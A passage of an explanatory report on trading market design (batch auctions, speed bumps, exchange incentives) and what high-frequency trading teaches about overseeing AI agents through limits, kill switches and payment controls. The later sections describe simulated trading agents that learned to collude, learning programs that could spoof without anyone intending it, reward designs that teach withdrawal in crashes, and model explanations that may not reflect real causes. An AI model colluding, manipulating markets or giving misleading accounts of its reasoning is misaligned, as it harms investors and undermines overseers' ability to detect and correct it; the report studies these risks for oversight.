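Firm A would have won in a continuous market. In the auction, buyers want 300 shares at 10.05 and 200 at 10.08, but only 100 are for sale. At 10.09 only Firm C is still willing to buy, so it gets the shares at that price even though its order came last. The market maker loses 1 cent per share instead of 8. Next time, A and B will bid more, which pushes the price towards 10.10 and the profit from sniping towards zero. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that if several firms bid the same price, the exchange divides the shares among them, so arriving early doesn't help.

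Speed still has some value just before an interval ends, when a fast firm's order may make it into the auction while a slower firm's does not. A formula in *Libra* (2019) gives the probability that two firms' orders land in the same auction:

probability = (length of interval − slower firm's delay) / length of interval

To reduce the advantage of speed, the interval between auctions has to be long compared with the time by which one firm trails another. If a firm is 10 microseconds behind its rival, a typical gap in the London races, and auctions are held every 100 milliseconds, their orders fall into different auctions only once in 10,000 times. If it is a millisecond behind and auctions are held every 2 milliseconds, this happens half the time.

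### Objections to batch auctions

Traders in a batch auction give up the certainty of an immediate trade. Someone who sees an offer at 10.02 in a continuous market can usually buy at that price right away, whereas in an auction she finds out only afterwards whether she has traded. A limit on her order protects her from a bad price, but she may still miss the trade. Even a wait of a tenth of a second, which a person would hardly notice, can matter to a program that has to trade in several markets at once.

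Such programs make it hard for one exchange to switch alone. A market maker that sells shares in an auction may want to buy futures as protection, but if futures trade continuously, their price can move before the market maker knows how many shares it has sold. US rules also make switching harder, because an exchange may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best one on another exchange, and that price can change many times during an auction interval. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, suggests a modified auction to deal with this.

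Traders also have a reason to wait until the last moment, so they can see the latest prices elsewhere. Keeping orders secret stops them from waiting to see rivals' bids, but not from waiting for news. An exchange could end each auction at a random time, so that anyone who waits risks missing it. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) examines this idea and notes that neither auctions nor continuous trading is best by every measure.

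Auctions may also do little to reduce other profits from speed. In *A Markov model of a limit order book* (2015), fast traders compete to take investors' most generously priced orders, and batch auctions reduce their profits only slightly. Budish and colleagues designed the auctions to stop a different activity, trading on news before a market maker can react.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would also make very brief crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear sniping would offer more shares. This is plausible for crashes that last a second or two. But the fund's sale in May 2010 took about 20 minutes, and auctions every tenth of a second would not have given people much more time to buy.

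### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best field evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held a batch auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the exchange's 100 largest companies, comparing November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020. They left out the months in between because of the turmoil at the start of the pandemic.

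| Average, in basis points | Auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact (market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders) | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Realised spread (what market makers keep) | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Effective spread (the sum of the two) | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The pandemic could have caused some of these changes, so Indriawan and colleagues matched each company with a similar one in South Korea, whose exchange did not make this switch. Relative to the Korean shares, price impact rose by 36%, the realised spread fell by 11% and the effective spread rose by 5%. Trading volume rose by 6%, and they think sniping caused the increase. Prices did not become clearly more accurate.

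Price impact increased, as the sniping model predicts, and the increase was largest in the most heavily traded shares. The increase in total trading costs is less certain. The estimates for the two components are +1.7 and −1.9 basis points, which roughly cancel out, but the direct estimate for the effective spread is an increase of about 1.1 basis points. Costs did not change in the least traded third of shares. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that continuous trading lets market makers sell unwanted shares sooner, which may offset some of their losses to snipers.

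Taiwan is also unusual. Its auctions were 50 times as long as those Budish and colleagues proposed. Market makers pay a tax of 15 basis points when they sell shares, which accounts for most of the realised spread. According to Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced new order types on the day it launched continuous trading, so the study measures the combined effect.

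Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from Taiwan's experience, that continuous trading narrows spreads and makes prices more stable. The firm is a large, fast market maker, so it has an interest in this view. But Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, also found that Taiwan's market improved between 2010 and 2014, when the exchange shortened the interval between auctions in four steps from 25 to 5 seconds. Intervals of 25 seconds may be too long, and neither study shows how well an interval of a tenth of a second would work.

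In Europe, some exchanges hold short auctions alongside continuous trading. These became popular after EU rules limited dark trading, in which traders don't show their orders in advance. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked the auctions to traders losing less to better-informed ones, though this offset only part of the liquidity lost to the limits. Since traders can choose between the two systems, the result may partly reflect who uses the auctions.

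### A delay for every order

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay helps because IEX's own computers can adjust some orders in the meantime. The delay alone doesn't change whether a sniper's order or a market maker's request to cancel arrives first, because both are delayed equally.

These are pegged orders, which are hidden from other traders and follow the best prices across all exchanges. Suppose those prices are 10.00 and 10.02, and an investor has a pegged order to sell halfway between them, at 10.01. The prices then jump to 10.04 and 10.06. A sniper tries to buy at 10.01, but while its order is waiting, IEX raises the investor's price to 10.05.

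A visible offer gets no such protection, so the delay does little for a market maker who quotes openly. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) cites a report that about 80% of trading on IEX involved hidden orders. IEX handled only about 2% of US share trading at the time, so its delay could hardly have had a large effect on trading costs across the market.

### A delay that spares market makers

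In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds. Market makers could avoid it by paying a higher fee and offering a minimum number of shares, usually 500 or more. They could then cancel an outdated offer while a sniper's order was still waiting. Baldauf and Mollner's theory implies that exempting cancellations from the delay can stop sniping.

But the delay also lets market makers avoid investors who aren't sniping. Suppose a fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges including Alpha each have 1,000 on offer. The fund sends an order to each. The other two exchanges execute theirs immediately, and Alpha's market maker sees those trades, guesses that someone is buying a large amount, and cancels its offer before the fund's third order gets through. The fund could prevent this by sending its order to Alpha early so that all three arrive together,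 but only if the delay is fixed rather than random.

Chen and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha did withdraw offers in this way. Fast market makers earned over a cent more per share there than on CX-2, a Canadian exchange with similar fees and no delay. The difference appeared only when offers exempt from the delay were present on Alpha, which is good evidence that the delay caused it. On other exchanges, market makers were left with more of the large, well-informed orders and widened their spreads. Alpha's spreads did not narrow, so the total cost of trading rose.

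Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, studied the same change and found no material effect on trading costs across the market. They worked for the Bank of Canada and the Canadian industry regulator, whose confidential records identify individual trading desks. Orders from small investors, which are the safest for market makers to trade with, had not moved from the main exchanges to Alpha as much as Chen and colleagues believed. The average trade on Alpha also grew from 150 to 260 shares. Large investors who used Alpha often paid slightly more but completed more of their orders.

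The regulatory records are better for tracing where small investors' orders went, so the claim that costs rose across the market remains in doubt. There is stronger evidence that Alpha's market makers avoided large orders. Anderson and colleagues also report that Alpha's frequent users became less likely to split an order between several exchanges at once. Alpha changed its fees on the same day it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect on the market as a whole is harder to isolate. According to TSX (2023), the exchange has since replaced the random delay with a fixed 1-millisecond delay, which should make it easier for funds to time their orders.

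### Charging for messages and trades

A fee on messages, meant to discourage HFT because fast firms send so many, can cost market makers more than snipers. Market makers send many of these messages to keep their prices up to date. Suppose each message costs a hundredth of a cent. A market maker that changes its quotes 100 times for every share it sells pays 1 cent per share, while a sniper that needs five messages pays a twentieth of a cent. The fee also discourages the market maker from cancelling outdated offers.

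Canada introduced such a fee in April 2012. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30% and that spreads widened by 9%. Institutions paid more when they traded immediately, but small investors did not. Both groups lost more to better-informed traders on orders they left waiting in the book.

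Korajczyk and Murphy found that the same fee made some large orders cheaper overall, despite the wider spreads. For investors as a group, though, the fee was a poor substitute for stopping sniping directly.

Taxes on trades are even less precise. France began taxing purchases of large French companies' shares at 0.2% in August 2012, and Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013. The French rate was about 40 times what sniping cost investors in London, but it applied only to shares a buyer still held at the end of the day, so an HFT firm that had sold everything by then paid nothing. Both countries also introduced a separate charge on some orders that firms changed or cancelled within half a second.

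Colliard and Hoffmann studied the French tax in *Sand in the Chips?* (2014). In later work, they found that it did not improve the market by driving out harmful traders. Trading volume fell, which made shares harder to trade. The tax may still be worthwhile for its revenue, but the French evidence gives little reason to use it against HFT. The model by Biais and colleagues supports a tax on investment in speed, which neither country introduced.

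### Why exchanges keep selling speed

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why US exchanges might refuse to offer batch auctions, even if the auctions would save investors money and so should attract customers. Investors can easily send orders to whichever exchange is cheapest, so competition has driven the average trading fee down to about a hundredth of a cent per share. But a firm that wants to be fast on Nasdaq has to buy fast data and space for its computers from Nasdaq. The three main US exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from such services in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees.

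In the theory, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions takes all the trading and can charge a fee for ending sniping. Once another exchange copies it, competition pushes that fee to zero, and nobody will pay for speed. For example, if each of three exchanges earns $10 million a year from selling speed, one that adopts auctions alone might earn $120 million instead. After a second exchange copies it, the first loses its fee, and none of the three can earn the $10 million a year from speed.

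| | The others trade continuously | Another exchange uses auctions |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange that trades continuously earns | $10 million | 0 |
| An exchange that uses auctions earns | $120 million | 0 |

Each exchange would like to be the only one with auctions, but all of them are worse off if they all switch. An exchange that expects rivals to copy it may therefore leave things as they are. All the exchanges can keep trading continuously if, for each of them,

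r × (yearly profit from adopting alone) ≤ yearly income from selling speed,

where r is the share of the value of all future profits that comes from the period before rivals copy. At an interest rate of 5%, the first year accounts for 4.8% of that value and the first two years for 9.3%. With a one-year lead, the left side is $5.7 million, so the exchange keeps selling speed. With a two-year lead it is $11.2 million, and the exchange adopts auctions.

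Budish and colleagues conclude that regulators need not force every exchange to change. Regulators could ban exchanges from copying a competitor's new design for a limited time, and a rough calculation suggests that one or two years might be enough. They could also make it cheaper to open a new exchange, which has no income from speed to lose. IEX had raised over $100 million by the time it won approval.

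The history of US exchanges fits this account. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which earned little from speed, asked to introduce a delay that spared approved market makers. This was the only proposal that would have fully dealt with sniping. Larger exchanges opposed it, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan in 2018. But the theory can't explain Taiwan, where one exchange dominated trading and had already been using auctions. Indriawan and colleagues point to a simpler motive there, which is that exchanges earn more when trading volume rises.

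Investors could set up a batch auction exchange, but each has little reason to pay for it because sniping costs most of them too little to notice, even though the total is billions of dollars a year. The firms and exchanges that share this money have much more reason to defend it.

### Where adoption stands in 2026

No major stock exchange uses frequent batch auctions as its main way of trading. US regulators approved auctions on one of Cboe's smaller exchanges in 2021, but only alongside continuous trading. In 2019 the SEC invited exchanges to propose new designs for rarely traded shares, and said it might stop other exchanges from trading those shares. Such a ban would protect an innovating exchange in the way Budish and colleagues recommend, though sniping is least common in rarely traded shares.

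Delays have made more progress. The SEC approved a new IEX options exchange that will delay orders and can cancel or reprice market makers' quotes for them. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court, arguing that the delay was anticompetitive and discriminatory (Minsky, 2026, *New IEX Options Exchange Is Anticompetitive, 11th Circ. Told*). The court ruled against Citadel Securities in May. According to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026), the judges found substantial evidence that sniping discourages market makers from offering to trade options. The SEC therefore had good enough grounds to approve the exchange, a lower standard than proof that investors will benefit. In October, OCC (2026), which settles US options trades, announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

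The SEC may also abolish the rule that stops exchanges from executing trades at worse prices than those available elsewhere. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior official expects this in the first quarter of 2027. An auction exchange would no longer need to check every trade against prices that change between auctions. But brokers would be freer to ignore its better prices, and the theory that an auction exchange would win customers depends on investors' orders going wherever the price is best.

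## What trading shows about controlling other fast autonomous agents

Michael Wellman, who helped build the simulation of an arbitrageur between two exchanges, has argued for years that trading can show how to control other autonomous agents. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) described finance as a critical and potentially fragile part of the economy where AI was already widespread. In an interview for *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), he explained that trading agents are hard to control because they react very fast, can be copied in large numbers, act independently and adapt to their surroundings. He hoped the lessons from regulating them would apply to far more advanced AI.

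High-frequency trading is good evidence about speed and independence. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because many of the fastest programs follow fixed rules. It is also weaker evidence about copies of the same agent, because rival trading firms write their own programs, whereas thousands of companies can rent the same language model.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broader study that Wellman also co-wrote, recommends learning from the regulation of financial markets. It divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where we want them to compete). Trading provides examples of all three. Parts of Knight's system miscoordinated when one recorded an order as complete and another kept buying. The race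 for speed is a conflict, and the simulated speculators that learned to hold back were colluding.

Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent do what its owner wants is not enough, because the owners' interests may clash. They add that errors that do little harm in one agent can compound in a network, and cite the study of the May 2010 flash crash by Kirilenko and colleagues.

Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, has compared automated trading to automated weapons. He uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which the two sides' weapons respond to each other and escalate before commanders can step in.

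### Doubts about the comparison

In February 2026, the AI Consortium, a group from banks, technology companies and universities that discusses AI with UK regulators, debated whether AI trading adds to the known risks of algorithmic trading. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members were unsure that it did. Others replied that AI differs in scale and is non-deterministic, so it can respond differently to the same situation.

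Suppose an agent makes a harmful trade once in every 10,000 times it meets a certain situation. A firm that tests this situation 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If 500 copies then each meet the situation 100 times a day, together they will make about five harmful trades a day. With a fixed-rule program, one test of exactly the same situation would have revealed the fault. However, an order limit applies regardless of why an agent placed an order, so the doubters have a point about the remedies even if AI makes testing harder.

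*Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*, a chapter in a handbook on financial ethics, is more optimistic. It argues that markets full of trading algorithms will evolve to work well if regulators don't restrict them too much, and that this is largely happening already. The fall in trading costs as computers took over supports this. But competition also produced the race for speed, and it gives US exchanges a reason to keep selling speed. Competition won't reliably remove harms that fall on others rather than on the firms causing them.

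According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that people have always had to worry that those acting for them might pursue other aims. This describes the problem between one owner and one agent well, but it doesn't cover May 2010, when many trading programs stopped trading exactly as their owners wanted and left the market without buyers.

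People can also draw the wrong lesson when they get the history wrong. Knight's loss happened after an incomplete update revived old code, and a limit that could stop orders would have contained the loss whatever the fault was. Davey's article attributes the loss to "one line of code" and says the firm accidentally ran test software, which would suggest that firms mainly need to test their code better.

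### What a futures exchange has that other systems lack

CME can pause all trading in the E-mini at once and identify which firm sent each order. Economists used its records to reconstruct the crash of May 2010. CME also has a clear signal to pause when a price is about to move too far. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as stock exchanges did after that crash.

Some financial markets lack these advantages too. When sterling fell in 2016, nobody could pause the whole currency market, and it had no common rule for cancelling trades. Other systems in which AI agents might act quickly are even less like a futures exchange.

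| | Can one body stop everyone? | Are participants identified? | Are records complete? | Does a number show trouble? | Can actions be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures | Yes | Yes, to the exchange | Mostly | Yes, the price | Sometimes |
| Payments | Only within one payment system | Account holders are, but their agents may not be | Yes, but split between firms | Partly, such as withdrawals per hour | Sometimes |
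| Online commerce | No, but large marketplaces can stop their own sales | Often not | Split between many firms | No common measure | Often, by refund |
| Cyber defence | No | Attackers are not | No, attackers may delete them | No single measure | Partly, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Weapons | No | Sometimes not in time | Each side keeps its own secret | No | No |

Payment systems are the closest equivalent to a futures exchange for AI agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, suggests using payment systems to control AI agents more generally. Authorities could require agents' payment accounts to be registered, cap what the agents spend, flag unusual activity and prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. An agent that has to buy computing time, for example, would then depend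 on an account that others can close. These controls would do little about an agent that causes harm without spending money.

Such controls depend on knowing who is acting. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorized an agent that is trying to use their account, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to accounts. This is safer for the bank but shuts out agents that customers want to use. The UK's FCA plans a less drastic solution, working with other regulators and AI companies on a framework for identifying agents and recording their authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for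 UK firms* (2026).

In online commerce, people still make most of the final decisions. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, notes that consumers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations, but that companies are working to automate the purchase too. A mistaken fridge order is easier to reverse than a fall in share prices because the buyer can return the fridge and no other customer has acted on the sale. Online commerce becomes more like trading when buyers' and sellers' agents adjust prices in response to each other.

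A pause works differently in cyber defence and war than in trading. When an exchange halts trading, it stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody can exploit the others' absence on that exchange. If a company switches off its defensive agents, the attackers continue. Two countries could agree to pause their automated weapons, but each would need to trust that the other had done so.

Delay can also be dangerous. Breeden points out that attackers can study a software patch to discover the flaw it repairs, so waiting to install it increases the risk of attack. But installing patches in a hurry can cause failures, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. The Bank of England expects AI to make updates more frequent and is unsure whether the technology will help attackers or defenders more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech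 bets* (2026). A circuit breaker can't resolve the choice between patching quickly and waiting, because both can do harm.

### Safe agents can form an unsafe system

The lesson from trading that carries over most easily is that testing agents one at a time can't show how they will behave together. It applies wherever many agents respond to the same event in a way that makes the situation worse for the others, even if there is no exchange, price or order book.

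A bank run is an example outside trading. Suppose customers want to move £2 billion out of a bank after a worrying rumour, and the bank can raise £500 million in cash per hour. If the withdrawals are spread evenly over a 40-hour working week, the bank needs only £50 million an hour, which it can easily raise. If the customers' AI agents move the money within ten minutes, the bank can raise only about £83 million in that time. It may then fail, though it would have survived the slower withdrawal and each agent did what its owner asked. Barr raised this danger in November, and the Financial Policy Committee also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits even when each works as intended.

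AI agents may also behave more alike than competing HFT programs do. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the three largest providers of AI models accessed online accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such providers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of relationships in that category, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider. Members of the AI Consortium noted that suppliers can change their models at short notice. A single update could therefore alter the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day, whereas the bad update at Knight affected one firm.

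Using different models would reduce this risk, but the Consortium's members said that fast agents with shared dependencies could still fail together. In May 2010, trading firms had written their own programs, but many of the programs stopped at the same time because the firms had all programmed them to treat a large price move as suspect.

Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of agents as well as single ones. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, similarly expects that as agents gain autonomy, risks will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. But it is hard to know which groups to test. A bank can test its own agents together, but it doesn't have its competitors' agents, and those may change the day after the test.

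### Approving limits instead of actions

AI agents that use language models are slower than HFT programs, but there may be too many of them for people to approve each action. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each take one action a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action properly. The company would need 500 people checking actions at all times. With fewer people, the checks would become a formality, like the hundreds of warnings that a Citigroup trader dismissed without reading.

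Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls that fit an agent's authority and potential impact, and doesn't require people to approve every output or action.

Trading suggests that people could instead approve the limits within which an agent may act. A customer might let an agent spend up to £2,000 on flights and hotels for a given week, but only with companies that offer refunds. The bank could enforce the spending limit even if the agent misunderstood the request. This limit would be much like a broker's pre-trade control, which a trader can get round by using several brokers. An agent could likewise exceed the limit by using several banks, unless the banks share information or the customer sets a limit on the total.

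People can still approve actions that are rare, large and hard to reverse. Waiting an hour for someone to confirm the sale of a house does little harm. Deciding what to do is much harder when an action is both urgent and irreversible, as with a weapon that has to respond to an incoming missile. Trading offers little guidance for such cases, because a firm that disconnects its programs usually loses only money.

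Someone also has to watch for problems that don't breach any limit. One member of the AI Consortium suggested that errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may then need to monitor the individual parts of an AI system in real time rather than its outputs. This could reveal a fault sooner, but 284 alerts went unheeded at Citigroup, which is a reason to let some monitors stop an agent automatically.

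### Competition can remove the time people need

Even if every firm obeys its limits, competition can push all of them towards less oversight. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have an advantage over agents that wait for people. Suppose an airline offers 100 cheap seats to whoever asks first. One travel company's agents take 30 seconds to confirm each booking with the customer, while another company's agents book at once. The second company gets the seats, so the first stops asking for confirmation. Both companies now make more mistaken bookings than they would with confirmation, and there are still only 100 cheap seats.

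The airline could collect requests for an hour and then draw lots. A delay of 30 seconds would no longer matter, so both companies could let customers confirm their bookings. A batch auction applies the same idea to trading. Slowing the contest can therefore remove a reason to take people out of decisions, as well as save money on equipment.

This remedy works only if somebody runs the contest and can change its rules, as an airline, marketplace or exchange can. Nobody can make a hacker wait until the end of the hour. A company that finds an intruder ten seconds sooner may also prevent some damage, so speed in cyber defence is often useful to society as well as to the company, unlike most of the speed that firms bought to win races on the London Stock Exchange.

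Making companies pay for the harm their agents do is another way to change incentives. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 four UK regulators said jointly that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it. Liability encourages companies to prevent harm they can foresee, but it is less useful against a bank run, because no single customer's agent causes the run and each customer has a right to withdraw their money.

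### How much authority AI agents have in finance

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England conducted with the FCA and published in October. Most of the findings are based on the 105 firms, out of 196 respondents, that answered the full survey. Business Quarter reports the shares of these firms that used agents with different levels of authority.

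| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set limits | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm that uses several kinds of agent can appear in several rows. Lewis Silkin says that, even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. These figures cover only AI agents, so they are consistent with computers already doing most professional trading. They also cover only the firms that took part. HK01 reports that 30% of institutions surveyed in Hong Kong in July and August 2026 used AI agents and another 25% were testing them, but the survey covered only 20 large financial groups and their affiliates.

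AI agents therefore have little direct control over trading so far, at least in the UK. This gives regulators time to prepare but few real failures to learn from. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has called for more testing of models and better reporting of incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. The FCA will extend its reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. This would help to record cases where a control works in time, which seldom become public in trading.

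### What central banks and regulators propose

Hall's statements show that officials have changed their view of how soon AI trading agents could become dangerous, though the dangers he names are much the same. In May 2024 he warned that trading agents based on deep learning might collude undetected or amplify shocks (*Monsters in the deep?*, Global Trading). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Commons). By November 2026 he was again warning of collusion and volatility, and also of a threat to liquidity (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski, 2026).

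The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* attributes part of this concern to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still regards the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited, but wants safeguards to grow along with agents' authority.

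Officials disagree somewhat about whether this requires new rules. Cyprus Mail described Breeden's June speech as the first time she had signalled a need for rules specific to AI. She said, more cautiously, that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones "may be needed". Hall did not call for new regulations in November, and the FCA told Parliament in October that its priority was to use its existing powers. The Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries, has developed 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. The areas Business Quarter lists are management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, all of which a firm can handle by itself.

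Breeden suggested research on two safeguards that go beyond single firms. One is a kind of circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The other is to build public objectives into the agents.

A market-wide switch could stop all trading or only the AI agents. Stopping only the agents would require firms to label their orders, since even regulators' account records don't show what kind of program chose an order. It could also make a crash worse by removing more buyers than sellers. Suppose AI agents have orders to sell 40 shares and buy 60, while other traders have orders to sell 60 and buy 40. The orders balance at 100 shares each way, but switching the agents off leaves 60 shares for sale and buyers for only 40. Stopping all trading avoids this problem, but traders who expect a halt may sell early, as in the magnet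 effect.

Members of the AI Consortium raised a different objection, that a kill switch might disrupt vital services, for example by blocking payments across the financial system. A stock market can close for 15 minutes without much harm to people who aren't trading, but a shop that can't accept payments may have to turn customers away at once. Depositors who expected a freeze on withdrawals would also have a reason to take their money out sooner.

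This objection is a reason to prepare a substitute before anyone needs the switch. Breeden asks, in the context of cyberattacks, whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as banks in Ukraine arranged to do in 2022. The same arrangements would make it easier to switch off a faulty agent. Without them, the people in charge might hesitate as long as Knight's engineers did, though in their case because they know the harm that stopping the agent would do.

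Building public objectives into agents seems more direct, but it works only if the objectives are well chosen. Suppose a firm rewards a market-making program for its profit minus £100 for every basis point by which it moves the price. On a calm day the program earns £300 and moves the price by 1 basis point, for a score of £200. During a crash it could earn £500 by buying and later reselling, but those trades would move the price by 8 basis points, for a score of −£300, while leaving the market would score zero. The program would therefore learn to leave when others most need buyers, even though the penalty was meant to keep prices stable.

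Regulators could instead reward trading programs for staying in the market when prices fall, but the reward would have to be large enough to offset their losses. In Paris, the fees banks received for supplying liquidity were tiny compared with what they lost in an average isolated fall. A firm that gave up profit for the public's benefit would also lose business to firms that didn't. A public objective would therefore probably have to apply to all competing firms, and regulators would need a way to check that each firm had trained its agents to pursue it.

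### Manipulation that nobody intended

Barr warned in 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation, according to *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped* (Fitzgerald, 2025). This is difficult to address in law because the legal definition of manipulation often depends on intent. In the US, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it before it traded. Prosecutors can look for messages in which a trader explains the plan, or for instructions to a programmer. If a program learned to spoof by itself, there may be no such evidence because nobody planned it.

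A program might bid for 5,000 shares at 9.99, sell 200 shares at 10.01 and then cancel the bid. An honest market maker might cancel because bad news arrived after the sale, while a spoofer would cancel because the bid was only meant to persuade someone to pay 10.01. The order records could look the same in both cases, and the developers of a program that learned this pattern might know only that it was profitable.

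If a developer rewards a program for misleading others, or a manager discovers that it does so and leaves it running, a court can examine that person's intent in the usual way. The hard case is when nobody knew, because a firm may then escape liability under a law that requires intent. Such a law may even give the firm a reason not to look closely at how its program makes money.

Investigators could study the program itself. Wellman's team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn what it looks like and how to detect it. Investigators could also retrain a program in a simulated market where other traders ignore the size of waiting orders. If the program stops placing large bids, it was probably using them to influence others. But investigators would need access to the program and its training method, and a simulator realistic enough to trust the result.

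Language models might leave more evidence, because they can write out their reasoning. One member of the AI Consortium thought that tracking this reasoning could help firms assess how a model's decisions had changed. But a model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its action, so it would be risky to treat the explanation as proof of wrongdoing or innocence.

A law can avoid the question of intent by prohibiting any order that is likely to mislead. EU rules on market abuse already do this to some extent, although criminal offences generally require intent. But honest market makers cancel orders all the time, so a rule based only on effects might discourage them from offering to trade.

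Regulators can also punish a firm for failing to control its program, as they did with Knight and Citigroup, even though nobody claimed that either firm had meant to place the orders. A firm could also have a duty to test learning programs for spoofing and stop any that do it. Such testing would be less effective against the simulated speculators that learned to hold back, because each of their orders looked normal. A firm testing one of these programs alone would see a cautious trader making a good profit, and could detect the problem only if it knew how its rivals' programs behaved.
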